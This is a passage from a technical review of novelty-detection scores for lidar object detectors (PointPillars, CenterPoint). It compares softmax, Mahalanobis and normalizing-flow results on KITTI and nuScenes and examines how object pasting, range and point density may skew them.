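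The comparison is somewhat biased towards the feature-based scores. Huang and colleagues tried several layers for each of these scores and report the one that did best on the unknown objects, while maximum softmax has no layer to choose. A developer without unknown objects could not select the layer this way. The confidence condition also removed every unknown object with a confidence below 0.3, and those are the objects that maximum softmax would have detected most easily. Removing them is reasonable for a driving system that discards such boxes anyway, but it means the softmax figures cover only the harder cases.

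Mutual information did worse than chance on the CARLA objects, with an AUROC of 45.04. The dropout passes disagreed less about these simulated objects than about real cars and pedestrians. This may be because Huang and colleagues placed the dropout layers only after the blocks that bring the three convolution outputs to a common resolution. The earlier layers compute the same features in every pass, so the passes can't disagree about those features.

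### Results by source

The overall figures hide large differences between the sources. Each cell below gives the AUROC followed by the FPR-95.

| Source of unknown objects | Maximum softmax | Predictive entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 96.04 / 10.39 | 85.34 / 35.55 | 88.34 / 37.49 | 93.63 / 19.90 |
| KITTI ignored objects | 95.58 / 21.23 | 78.65 / 41.66 | 86.25 / 54.35 | 85.81 / 31.17 |
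| KITTI false positives | 82.84 / 36.41 | 86.92 / 29.69 | 72.48 / 59.52 | 91.71 / 16.25 |
| Waymo vehicles | 83.18 / 52.17 | 80.64 / 53.69 | 88.30 / 43.53 | 85.44 / 33.03 |

Maximum softmax is the best score on the CARLA and ignored objects, and the flow is the best on the KITTI false positives. On the Waymo vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance has the best AUROC and the flow the best FPR-95. The flow and maximum softmax have similar AUROC on the CARLA and Waymo objects, and Huang and colleagues call them comparable there, but their FPR-95 differs much more. The flow accepts about twice as many CARLA objects as maximum softmax, while maximum softmax accepts over half of the Waymo vehicles and the flow accepts a third.

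The mix of sources therefore affects which score ranks first overall. If each source counted equally, maximum softmax would have an average AUROC of 89.4 and the flow 89.1, reversing their order. The flow would still have the better FPR-95, at 25 compared with 30.

The results on the KITTI false positives, the bike racks and signs that started this line of research, are the best argument for feature density. The flow accepts only 16% of these objects, compared with 36% for maximum softmax. They are in the test because the detector labelled them as pedestrians, often with high confidence, so a score based on that confidence is at a disadvantage. The flow's lower rate fits the expectation that feature vectors hold information that the class outputs lack.

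The Mahalanobis distance uses vectors from the same layer as the flow but is nearly 20 AUROC points worse on these objects, so the vectors must contain information that the Gaussian model doesn't capture. The covariance matrix may be the cause. If Huang and colleagues shared one matrix across classes, as Lee and colleagues do, it mostly describes cars, which are the most common class in KITTI and often contribute several vectors each. The false positives are all labeled pedestrian, so their deviation from the pedestrian mean would be scaled by how cars vary. The Mahalanobis distance would then work better on the Waymo diggers and excavators, which are more like cars, and its FPR-95 is in fact better on Waymo than on the other source of real vehicles and signs. Fitting a separate matrix for each class would test this explanation, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

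Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They observe that the flow does better on CARLA and the KITTI false positives, the two sources whose objects have high aleatoric uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty (the kind that mutual information estimates). With only four sources in total, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

They conclude that no single score works for every kind of unknown object and suggest combining several, which they leave to future work. In their examples, the flow and maximum softmax each catch some objects that the other misses. The simplest combination would reject a detection if either score exceeds its threshold. But if each threshold rejects 5% of known objects, the two together could reject up to 10%, so both would have to be loosened to stay at 5%, which would remove some of the benefit.

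### Which layer worked best

The backbone feature map worked best for the flow and the Mahalanobis distance, and conv8x, the output of the last convolution block, worked best for the one-class SVM. Huang and colleagues don't give figures for the other layers, saying only that the backbone features beat the logits by a large margin with the Mahalanobis distance.

They present this as a departure from image classification, where they credit Lee and colleagues with using the logits. But Lee and colleagues define their basic score on the penultimate layer, just before the class outputs. The backbone feature map has that position in PointPillars, so its advantage over the logits is consistent with the original method. The results do conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that, in image classification, earlier layers often work better than the final features.

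Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) had made the case for early layers most directly, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*. They fitted a one-class SVM to each layer of an image classifier and used a set of unknown images to find the layer with the fewest errors, which was an early layer for every classifier they tried. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the SVM accepted 7.9% of unknown images from the TinyImageNet dataset, compared with 36.2% for maximum softmax. Abdelzad and Czarnecki later took part in the PointPillars study, so the same group got opposite results in the two settings.

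Their explanation is that late layers keep the information that separates the classes, while early layers describe the training data in general. This should also apply to a lidar detector, but the two experiments use features differently. Abdelzad and colleagues average the magnitude of each channel over the whole image, so even an early layer summarizes the entire input. Huang and colleagues use a single cell. In an early layer, that cell depends on a small patch of ground, which may contain only one corner of a car, and that can look much like a corner of a digger. Later layers draw on a wider area and can capture more of the object's shape.

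The unknown images also came from other datasets, so any overall difference in texture or processing helped to identify them. In the lidar test, however, known and unknown objects appear in the same scan.

The one-class SVM may also have done poorly because of its settings. Huang and colleagues used γ = 2.0. If γ has its usual meaning, the SVM computes the similarity of two vectors as $\exp(-\gamma\,\lVert v - v'\rVert^2)$. Two conv8x vectors that differ by 0.1 in each of their 256 entries have a squared distance of 2.56 and a similarity of about 0.006. Unless the features were scaled down first, even very similar cars would seem unrelated. An AUROC of 65 from one setting is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that one-class SVMs may not suit this task.

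The preference for later layers has some support from the trained classifier of Kösel and colleagues, which also did best with CenterPoint's neck.

### Does pasting give the objects away?

Kösel and colleagues object that pasted objects don't block the laser and that the intensities of their points don't match the rest of the scan. A detector could use these differences, which are unrelated to novelty, to spot the pasted objects, so success on them may not carry over to real driving. Kösel and colleagues therefore test on rare objects already present in the nuScenes scans.

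Pasting an object into a scan produces the wrong occlusion. A real bike rack stops the beams that hit it and leaves gaps in the points on the ground and the wall behind it. A pasted rack leaves no gaps, because the scan still contains every point that the laser recorded when the rack wasn't there. If a parked van stands between the sensor and the pasted rack, the rack's points still appear, even though the van would have blocked the beams. The object feature vector depends on a wide patch of ground, so it may register some of these errors. The known objects in the test are real and leave normal gaps, so a score could separate them from the pasted objects partly by detecting the pasting.

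Huang and colleagues anticipated this objection and left out the shadows on purpose, because PointPillars is already trained on pasted objects without shadows. Its training procedure copies annotated cars, pedestrians and cyclists from other scans into the current one to give the detector more examples. The detector has therefore learned to recognize ordinary cars even when they have no shadow.

This is a good answer for the detector's labels, but a weaker one for density scores. Training on pasted cars makes the class outputs less sensitive to a missing shadow, but it doesn't train the rest of the feature vector this way, and the density model uses the whole vector. Huang and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted the density models to scans with pasted objects or to unaltered ones. If the scans were unaltered, every known object in the fit had a natural shadow, so even a pasted car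 could look novel. That would give the flow an unfair advantage over maximum softmax.

Kösel and colleagues turned off the pasting of known objects when they trained their own classifier to recognise unknown objects on CenterPoint, because pasting made the results worse. The results may have worsened because pasted and real objects have different features, or simply because pasting upset the balance of the training data.

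The study doesn't include a control experiment that could settle much of this, in which ordinary cars from other KITTI scans are pasted in by the same procedure and scored for novelty. If the pasted cars scored like cars already in the scans, the missing shadows would matter little, and if they scored like bike racks, the reported AUROCs would be too high.

Huang and colleagues say they adjusted the intensities of the pasted objects to match KITTI's distribution, but they also list realistic intensities among their planned improvements, so they evidently did not consider the problem solved. The results by source give a rough check, because the ignored objects and false positives come from KITTI's own sensor, while the CARLA and Waymo objects don't. If foreign intensities or beam patterns made objects easier to identify as unknown, the scores should work better on the CARLA and Waymo objects.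 The flow shows no such pattern, averaging 89.5 on those two sources and 88.8 on the two from KITTI. The Mahalanobis distance does have its two highest AUROCs on CARLA and Waymo, but the sources also contain different kinds of objects, so this is only a hint that its results there may be inflated.

Range may also confound the results. Huang and colleagues resampled known and unknown objects to balance the classes, so that the many cars in KITTI don't dominate the results, but they don't mention balancing by range or point count. Each pasted object keeps its original range, so the distribution of ranges in the test depends on the source. If the CARLA objects were mostly close to the sensor and the known objects were spread more widely, a score that depends on point count could separate the two groups even if it didn't measure novelty.

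Co-author Van Duong Nguyen also described the work of Huang and colleagues in a master's thesis submitted to the University of Waterloo in January 2022. The thesis adds a contrastive loss, a training term that typically pulls feature vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This is meant to improve both the detector and the novelty scores. The thesis abstract reports an improvement over the baseline on KITTI, with results that again depend on the type of unknown object, but mentions no breakdown by range or point count.

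## Do the results carry over to CenterPoint?

The flow's good results on PointPillars did not carry over to CenterPoint. In 2024, Kösel and colleagues compared novelty scores on CenterPoint, using unknown objects that were already in the scans, and the flow came last. Maximum softmax had nearly the same AUROC as on PointPillars. The two studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why the flow did poorly.

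### The nuScenes benchmark

The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam lidar. Its official detection task covers ten classes and excludes several rarer ones that the annotators labelled. Kösel and colleagues treat objects in the excluded classes as unknown. They test on the 150 validation scenes because the test scenes lack the necessary labels.

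| Known class | Objects | Unknown class | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 80,004 | Pushable or pullable object | 3,332 |
| Pedestrian | 34,347 | Debris | 620 |
| Barrier | 26,992 | Bicycle rack | 274 |
| Truck | 15,704 | Stroller | 131 |
| Traffic cone | 15,597 | Police vehicle | 73 |
| Trailer | 4,159 | Animal | 37 |
| Bus | 3,158 | Ambulance | 30 |
| Construction vehicle | 2,678 | Personal mobility device | 16 |
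| Motorcycle | 2,508 | Wheelchair | 0 |
| Bicycle | 2,381 | | |
| Reported total | 204,528 | Reported total | 4,513 |

The known classes in the table add up to 187,528, exactly 17,000 less than the reported total, which is probably an error. Pushable or pullable objects, such as carts, make up 74% of the unknown objects, so a score that detects these objects but misses every animal and ambulance would still appear to work well overall.

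Removing the scans with unknown objects, about 35% of the training data, lowered the detector's mean average precision on the known classes only slightly, from 55.61 to 54.06. But carts and strollers usually appear where there are many people, so the remaining training scans probably show fewer crowds than the validation scans. A density model fitted to them may then assign a slightly lower density to a pedestrian in a crowd.

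### The results

Kösel and colleagues compare the flow with five scores computed from the class outputs. CenterPoint gives each detection ten logits $l_1, \dots, l_{10}$, one per known class. The default score is the detector's own confidence, and MaxLogit is the largest logit. Maximum softmax is the largest of the values $\exp(l_c)/\sum_j \exp(l_j)$, and ODIN is the maximum softmax after dividing all logits by 1,000. A low value of any of these four scores suggests an unknown object, as does a high value of the fifth, the energy score $-\log\sum_c \exp(l_c)$.

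The table gives the results for the voxel version of CenterPoint, in percent. The last two columns come from ALOOD, in which Kösel and colleagues tested the logit scores again on the pillar version.

| Score | AUROC, voxel | FPR-95, voxel | AUPR-E, voxel | AUROC, pillar | FPR-95, pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.87 | 44.60 | 13.74 | 90.44 | 45.99 |
| ODIN | 87.82 | 48.63 | 11.05 | 88.84 | 56.46 |
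| MaxLogit | 85.89 | 55.85 | 10.02 | 85.64 | 66.90 |
| Default score | 85.10 | 63.00 | 7.91 | 85.21 | 70.48 |
| Energy | 82.15 | 73.80 | 5.27 | 78.76 | 89.17 |
| Normalizing flow | 66.98 ± 13.4 | 85.88 ± 8.0 | 2.98 ± 1.1 | – | – |

The flow's figures are means and standard deviations over five random seeds. On CenterPoint, it accepts an average of 86 out of 100 unknown objects as known, while random scoring would accept 95. On PointPillars, it accepts 27.

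The logit scores also differ a lot, although they all use the same ten numbers. A likely reason is that each of CenterPoint's class heatmaps has its own sigmoid, so the logits of different classes don't have to compete. Suppose that a distant car has a logit of −1 for car and −6 for truck, and a cart has 1 for pedestrian and 0 for bicycle. With only these two logits each, the scores are:

| Object | MaxLogit | Energy | Maximum softmax |
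|---|---|---|---|
| Distant car | −1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cart | 1 | −1.31 | 0.73 |

MaxLogit and energy rank the car as more novel because its logits are low, while maximum softmax ranks the cart as more novel because its bicycle logit is nearly as high as its pedestrian logit. ODIN divides the logits by 1,000, which makes the softmax almost linear, so it ranks detections roughly by the gap between the largest logit and the average one. Its results also fall between those of maximum softmax and MaxLogit. Kösel and colleagues don't publish the logits, so this explanation is untested.

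Soum-Fontez and colleagues found a similar ranking on Argoverse 2, where ODIN has an AUROC of 85.9, MaxLogit and the default score both have 76.6, and energy has 65.8. They did not test a flow.

Maximum softmax has nearly the same AUROC on CenterPoint as on PointPillars (89.95), but the two softmax scores are different quantities. Huang and colleagues changed the output layer of PointPillars to produce a softmax distribution during training. Kösel and colleagues applied the softmax after training, to logits that CenterPoint had learned with separate sigmoids.

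### Why did the flow fail?

If the flow on PointPillars partly detected missing shadows and other traces of pasting, it should do worse on real objects than on pasted ones. Maximum softmax should decline less, because these traces affect the class outputs less. The AUROCs fit both predictions, but they would also fit if the flow had failed for some unrelated reason.

The real unknown objects also have different surroundings. The PointPillars test probably left out many crowded scenes, whereas carts in nuScenes often have someone holding them. In examples from Kösel and colleagues, CenterPoint detected a pedestrian with a cart as a bicycle and a pedestrian, and a stroller as a bicycle and several pedestrians. The vector at the centre of such a box also reflects the people next to it, which could give it a low novelty score under a density model.

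Still, the vectors contain enough information to separate many of these objects. A classifier that Kösel and colleagues trained on the neck vectors alone reached an AUROC of 88.58. The flow uses the same vectors, so it can't have failed because the detector maps known and unknown objects to the same place in feature space.

KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and nuScenes' has 32, so an object at the same range gets about half as many points or fewer in nuScenes. Detectors on nuScenes usually compensate by merging ten scans, and the default settings that Kösel and colleagues use presumably do too. At 20 scans per second, a car driving at 50 km/h moves about 6 m between the first and last of the ten. Soum-Fontez and colleagues criticise nuScenes for the trails of points this leaves behind moving objects. The trails give moving and parked cars different shapes, so the density model has to cover both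 and may also have to assign some density to shapes in between.

According to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, Argoverse 2 has two 32-beam sensors and doesn't have this problem, but the logit scores do worse on it than on nuScenes. Denser scans alone don't seem to make unknown objects easy to find. However, Argoverse 2 also has different classes, and the study uses different matching rules. The study also doesn't test a flow, so it can't show whether sparse or merged scans hurt density models in particular.

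nuScenes has ten known classes instead of three, and they cover several of the unknown objects in the PointPillars study. Motorcycles have their own class, and diggers and excavators count as construction vehicles. The remaining unknown objects must differ from a wider range of known objects, including traffic cones and barriers, which may resemble debris or a bicycle rack. A flow with a single Gaussian as its target also assigns some density to the gaps between classes, and ten classes have many more gaps than three. It's unclear how much this matters, since nobody has fitted the flow to only three of the nuScenes classes, or fitted a separate flow to each class.

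**Longer vectors.** The CenterPoint neck has 512 channels and the PointPillars backbone map has 384. Extra features that contain no information about novelty add noise to a density score. A Gaussian model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that known objects follow a standard Gaussian in $k$ dimensions, and that unknown objects have the same spread but a mean shifted by a squared distance $\delta$. The squared distance from the origin then averages $k$ for known objects and $k+\delta$ for unknown ones, with variances $2k$ and $2k+4\delta$. If both distributions are close to normal,

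$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{4k+4\delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $k = 384$, a shift of $\delta = 53.6$ gives an AUROC of 90%. With the same shift and $k = 512$, it is 87%. The flow lost 23 points, so the extra length can explain only a small part of the loss unless it also made the flow harder to train.

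An experiment by Soum-Fontez and colleagues seems to suggest a larger effect. When they replaced a 192-channel feature map with a 512-channel one, the AUROC of their trained classifier fell from 85.2 to 77.3. But the two maps come from different layers. When they also interpolated the feature vector at the box centre, the AUROC with 512 channels rose to 88.6, although interpolation made almost no difference with 192. They report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

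The strongest evidence points to unstable training of the flow. All scores on CenterPoint use the same fixed detector and set of detections, so the standard deviation of 13.4 comes entirely from the flow. On PointPillars, the standard deviation was 0.5, even though Huang and colleagues also repeated the pasting and the model training each time.

Kösel and colleagues don't list the results of the five runs, but the mean and standard deviation imply that the best run's AUROC was between 73% and about 94%. At the upper end, the flow would have beaten maximum softmax in that run. A developer without unknown objects to test on wouldn't know which run to choose, though. The density the flow assigns to held-out known objects would reveal a bad fit, but a better fit doesn't guarantee a better ranking of unknown objects.

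The flow is also very large. If each of its 32 layers uses two separate networks with one hidden layer, it has about 34 million weights, more than the 30 million in the CenterPoint detector of Soum-Fontez and colleagues. Kösel and colleagues don't say how long they trained it. A flow whose training stopped too early, or that overfit the training vectors, could vary this much between seeds.

Instability is probably not the whole explanation, because the average is so low that at least some runs must have been poor by any standard. The low average also doesn't show whether the training was badly set up or CenterPoint's features are hard for any flow to model. No published experiment separates the five causes. The closest step would be to run the flow on the pillar version of CenterPoint, which shares its input encoding with PointPillars, but ALOOD does not include the flow in its tables.

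### The missing Mahalanobis result

The Mahalanobis distance would be a useful check because it needs no random training, so the same detector and training vectors always give the same class means and covariance matrix. If its AUROC on CenterPoint were near the 84% it reached on PointPillars, the flow's training would be the most likely problem. If it were near 67%, the features or the test objects would be the more likely problem.

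The 2024 study, ALOOD, and Soum-Fontez and colleagues all leave the Mahalanobis distance out of their results. The first two do mention that Huang and colleagues tested it. There seems to be no published result for the Mahalanobis distance on CenterPoint detections, on nuScenes or any other dataset.

Other work tests novelty scores on individual lidar points. Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues use Mahalanobis distances in a segmentation network, and *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains an energy score in such a network. Neither shows how the Mahalanobis distance would rank CenterPoint's boxes.

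### Are CenterPoint's features Gaussian?

Whether a Mahalanobis distance would work depends partly on how CenterPoint's object features are distributed. Perez, Agudo and colleagues studied these features in *Class Prototypical Loss for Enhanced Feature Separation in 3D Object Detection*, to improve the detector, not to find unknown objects. They used a two-stage CenterPoint and read vectors at five positions per object, which gives 330 numbers for each object.

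They projected the feature vectors of annotated nuScenes objects onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The ten classes formed distinct groups. They then trained a second detector with all ten classes merged into one, and its features still formed groups by original class, although similar classes mixed more.

This second result is encouraging for novelty scores. The merged detector wasn't trained to tell buses from traffic cones, but their features were still separate. A cart's features might therefore also be separate from those of other objects. But t-SNE distorts the shapes of groups and the spaces between them, so a plot with ten clear groups doesn't show that each is Gaussian.

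Perez and colleagues also measured the separation directly. For classes $a$ and $b$, they took 2,000 validation objects from each and computed the average Euclidean distance $d_{ab}$ over all pairs. They divided it by the average distance within the classes:

$$r_{ab} = \frac{2\,d_{ab}}{d_{aa}+d_{bb}}$$

A class compared with itself has a ratio of 1. The average ratio was 1.10 for similar classes, such as truck and bus, and 1.39 for distinct ones. These figures come from a model that used ten merged scans and extra "virtual" points produced using cameras, so a lidar-only detector might separate the classes less well.

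Perez and colleagues take 1.10 to mean that similar classes lie very close together. That depends on how many directions the features really vary in. If both classes have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $k$ independent directions and their means are $\Delta$ apart, the ratio is roughly

$$r \approx \sqrt{1+\frac{\Delta^2}{2k\sigma^2}}$$

With $k = 330$ directions, a ratio of 1.10 puts the means almost 12 standard deviations apart, and the classes would hardly overlap. With 5 directions, the means would be about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and a boundary halfway between them would misclassify nearly a quarter of the objects. The detector confuses similar classes, which suggests that the effective number of directions is much smaller than 330.

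They then trained the detector with an additional loss, the average Mahalanobis distance of annotated objects from the mean of their class, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The basic form of this loss raised the ratio to 1.32 for similar classes and 2.70 for distinct classes. Mean average precision rose from 67.04 to 67.95 with the basic form and to 68.80 with the full version. With a single scan and no virtual points, it rose more, from 42.71 to 46.56.

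The Gaussian description is therefore useful for training, but that doesn't show how well it fits the features. Testing the fit would require comparing the squared distances of held-out objects with the chi-squared distribution. If the 330 features are Gaussian, the squared distances should average 330, with a standard deviation of about 26. Perez and colleagues don't report this comparison or test unknown objects. Their loss could help a novelty score by making the known classes more compact, or hurt it by also pulling a cart's features towards those of the pedestrians it resembles.

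They computed the class means and covariances only from objects with at least 60 laser points, so that the objects would be representative of their class. Novelty scoring can't be limited to such objects, because it must also cover pedestrians who return only a handful of points.

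## How do range, occlusion and point density distort the score?

A feature-density score treats an unusual feature vector as a sign of an unusual object. But the vector also depends on how many laser points land on the object, and a car gets thousands at 8 m but only a few dozen at 45 m. A known car with few points can therefore look novel, and an unknown object with few points can look like a known one. Simple geometry explains why point counts fall with range, and several studies show that detector performance varies with range. No published study seems to measure how a feature-density score itself changes with range or point count, so the effect on the score is largely inferred.

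### How range thins out the points

A lidar sensor sends out its beams at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with range. Two neighbouring beams that differ by a small angle $\alpha$, in radians, hit a surface facing the sensor about $r\alpha$ apart, where $r$ is the range. If neighbouring columns of points differ by $\alpha$ and neighbouring rows by $\beta$, each point accounts for an area of $r^2\alpha\beta$. A surface of area $A$ then returns about

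$$n \approx \frac{A}{r^2\,\alpha\beta}$$

points, so doubling the range leaves a quarter of them.

In *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction*, Engels, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps between lidar points on four cars in KITTI. At 16 m, the points were 9 cm apart vertically and 5 cm horizontally. At that spacing, a surface of 0.7 m², about the size of a standing person seen from the front, returns about 156 points. If the count falls with the square of distance, the same person returns about 400 points at 10 m, 25 at 40 m and 6 at 80 m.

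With so few points, exactly where the beams fall also matters. At 80 m, the rows of beams are 45 cm apart and the columns 25 cm. A person 1.7 m tall and 0.4 m wide covers three or four rows and one or two columns, so the point count can range from three to eight, and a small step to the side can double it.

Real point counts follow the inverse-square rule only roughly. The table compares the point counts for the cars in Engels and colleagues, and for three objects in *Range Adaptation for 3D Object Detection in LiDAR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2019), with the counts the rule predicts from the nearest object in each set.

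| Set | Range | Points | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | 7.6 m | 1,797 | – |
| | 16.0 m | 627 | 405 |
| | 24.4 m | 226 | 174 |
| | 43.0 m | 25 | 56 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 m | 1,305 | – |
| | 13 m | 606 | 494 |
| | 26 m | 167 | 124 |

These are different objects, and their size and heading also affect the count. A car the size of the PointPillars template has 2.4 times as much surface facing the sensor from the side as from behind. Averages over many cars are more reliable. *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization* (Corral-Soto, Grandhi and colleagues, 2023) gives about 2,000 to 5,000 points for cars within 10 m, depending on the dataset, and 30 to 100 for cars between 40 and 50 m.

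Ground points thin out even faster, because the beams hit the ground at a shallow angle. For a sensor at height $h$, successive rings of ground points are about $r^2\beta/h$ apart. KITTI's lidar is 1.73 m above the road, so the rings are about 0.3 m apart at 10 m and 5 m apart at 40 m. A nearby car therefore has ground points all around it, while a car at 40 m may stand between two rings and have no ground points around it.

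Point density also depends on the sensor. The main Waymo lidar has a vertical spacing of about 0.18°, or 6 cm at 20 m. The 40-beam lidar of the driving dataset ONCE has spacings from 0.3° to 1.7°, so its rows are between 10 and 59 cm apart at 20 m, depending on the direction of the beam. Two objects at the same range can have very different point counts because of this spacing alone.

Merging scans further weakens the link between range and point count. Detectors on nuScenes usually merge ten scans, which gives an object about ten times as many points, or about as many as a single scan would give at a third of the range. If neither the object nor the recording car is moving, the ten scans hit nearly the same places, so the extra points add little information about shape.

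Finally, every object hides its own far side. From most sensor angles, the laser points on a car form an L when seen from above, tracing its two visible sides. In *Labels Are Not Perfect*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated how precisely the laser points determine the boxes that annotators draw around vehicles in KITTI and Waymo. The uncertainty was smallest at the corner nearest the sensor and grew towards the farthest corner. It also rose with range and fell with point count, though the effect of point count is almost built in, because the method infers each box from its points. Still, the centre of a car with few points, where many methods read the feature vector, is uncertain even in the training labels.

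### From missing points to a shifted vector

The lost points change what PointPillars computes at several stages. The numbers below are for a car 1.5 m high seen from the side, and follow from the gaps that Engels and colleagues measured.

| Range | Rows of points on the car | Columns per pillar | Points per pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 27 | 5.1 | 137 |
| 40 m | 7 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 70 m | 4 | 0.7 | 4, with about a quarter of the pillars empty |

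The pillar encoder keeps only the largest values, and the maximum of many values tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. If the values were independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the expected maximum would be 2.6 for 137 points, 1.5 for nine and 1.0 for four. Points in the same pillar are not independent, so the real decline will differ. Still, the encoder's output can depend on point count even though the count is not one of its inputs. In a pillar with a single point, the point is its own mean, so the three numbers that describe its offset from the mean are zero.

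The voxel grid also hides part of the loss of points with distance. In *OccAM's Laser* (2022), Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues divided KITTI scans into 20 cm voxels and found that a car at 10 m fills about four times as many voxels as a car at 50 m. The inverse-square rule predicts 25 times as many points, so most of the loss is in the number of points per voxel, not in the number of filled voxels. *GACE* (2023), a later paper from the same group, notes that dividing a scan into voxels discards some information about point count.

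A detector may depend more on which cells contain points than on the values in those cells. Engels and colleagues tested this with a detector that converts the scan into an image seen from above. Its average precision on cars of moderate difficulty was 73.1 when the input gave the greatest height in each cell, and 72.9 when it recorded only whether each cell contained any points. The detector evidently relied mostly on the pattern of filled cells, and gaps between the beams break up that pattern. PointPillars has a richer encoder and may make more use of the values in each cell.

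The convolutions then bring in points from a wider patch of ground, the cell's receptive field. If a receptive field contains no points, all its inputs are zero, and the network computes the same vector wherever this happens, except at the edges of the map. Removing all of an object's points must therefore produce this vector, whatever the object's class, if no other points are nearby. How the vector changes as points are removed is unknown, but the vectors for sparse cars, pedestrians and carts could all move closer to the same place in feature space.

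The vector at an object's centre may also depend entirely on points elsewhere on the object. *FSHNet* (2025) discusses how detectors that compute features only at filled voxels may have no feature at an object's centre. PointPillars and CenterPoint avoid this problem because their 2D convolutions also pass information through empty cells. But if the laser reaches only one side of a car, all the information about the car at its centre comes from that side, and fewer points there provide less information. According to *RayMamba* (2026), a wider receptive field is often not enough when a distant object is already sparse and fragmented.

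Sparse points also make it harder to locate an object's centre. When the lidar returns come only from the rear of a car, the detector has to estimate the car's length, and an error of 0.5 m in the length moves the estimated centre by 0.25 m. The novelty score then uses a feature vector from slightly off the true centre.

Neighbouring objects can fall within the same receptive field, but their relative weight doesn't necessarily grow with range. A pedestrian and the car next to her lose points at the same rate, so the car has about the same share of the points at 40 m as at 10 m. Occlusion can change the shares by removing most of the pedestrian's points and none of the car's, and her feature vector may then depend more on the car than on her.

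### Do detectors behave differently at long range?

Most of the evidence concerns detection accuracy. Engels and colleagues compared a network trained on all KITTI cars with two identical networks, one trained on cars within 25 m and the other on cars farther away. The two training ranges overlapped by 5 m to avoid cutting objects in half. For the test, they divided the field at 35 m instead. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty at two minimum overlaps between the predicted and annotated boxes.

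| Range | Required overlap | One network | Two networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35 m | 0.7 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| 35–70 m | 0.7 | 43.7 | 46.5 |
| 0–35 m | 0.5 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| 35–70 m | 0.5 | 60.9 | 75.1 |

Each of the two networks had less training data than the single network, yet the pair did better, by 14 points for distant cars with the looser requirement. Engels and colleagues conclude that near and far cars need different features. This is plausible, but the pair also has twice as many weights as the single network, and Engels and colleagues don't test a single network of that size.

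The far network also gave confidences that were too high, which Engels and colleagues attribute to its being trained without nearby cars. They therefore couldn't rank both networks' boxes in one list and instead averaged the precision of the two ranges. The confidence a network gives a sparse car can evidently depend on whether its training data also included dense ones.

Corral-Soto and colleagues looked at the effect of dense objects on training. They thinned out the points within 10 m of the sensor, left the rest of the scan unchanged, and trained several detectors on the result. They also thinned the test scans in the same way. For CenterPoint, the mean average precision by range was:

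| Range | Waymo, original | Waymo, thinned | ONCE, original | ONCE, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 71.67 | 71.64 | 61.49 | 63.15 |
| 10–20 m | 67.36 | 69.60 | 58.34 | 59.13 |
| 20–30 m | 57.37 | 57.16 | 48.57 | 50.02 |
| 30–40 m | 45.62 | 44.71 | 38.45 | 39.93 |
| 40–50 m | 30.27 | 32.19 | 32.86 | 33.46 |
| Over 50 m | 18.12 | 18.40 | 22.00 | 22.09 |

The decline with range is large on both datasets. The effect of thinning is much smaller, and on Waymo it is negative in three of the six ranges. Corral-Soto and colleagues infer that detectors have a learning bias towards dense objects near the sensor. Thinning could also help for a simpler reason, by turning nearby cars into extra examples of sparse ones. The paper reports only one value per setting and uses 5% of the Waymo data, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

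Wang and colleagues come closest to studying the features themselves. They added a discriminator, a small network that learns to classify features from inside the detector as coming from within 40 m or beyond, while training the detector to produce features that the discriminator could not distinguish. A second loss pulled the features of each far object towards an average of the features of near objects. For the voxel-based detector SECOND, average precision on moderate-difficulty cars rose from 5.52 to 7.02 between 60 and 70 m, and from 77.12 to 78.31 over the full range.

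The gains from this training suggest that range changes the features, because the training should have had little effect if near and far features had already been alike. The evidence is indirect, because extra losses can improve a network for other reasons. Wang and colleagues also left out the area closest to the sensor, because the recording car casts a shadow there and the discriminator could have recognised near features by this pattern alone.

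An older result suggests, by contrast, that distance does not make vehicles less familiar to a detector. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, estimated two kinds of uncertainty in the boxes that a lidar detector predicts for vehicles. An extra output estimated the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise in the observation. Forty dropout passes estimated the epistemic uncertainty, which should be high for objects unlike those in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty rose with range (correlation 0.537), so distant vehicles were harder to locate, but epistemic uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with range (−0.029).

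This result doesn't rule out a distortion of feature density. The dropout layers came after the convolutions, so all 40 passes started from the same feature map. The later layers can give stable boxes for distant cars even if their feature vectors are far from those of nearby cars, and a density model's score would still reflect that difference. The test also covered only vehicles that the detector found with a probability above 0.5. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every kind of novelty score rises with range.

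Recent work still treats long range as a problem. *Point Virtual Transformer* (2026) states that lidar-only detectors perform significantly worse on distant objects. *ATN3D* (2026) finds that very few studies address the problem and mentions one, by Khoche and colleagues, that again uses separate networks for middle and long range. Both papers focus on detecting distant objects and don't examine where the objects' vectors lie in feature space.

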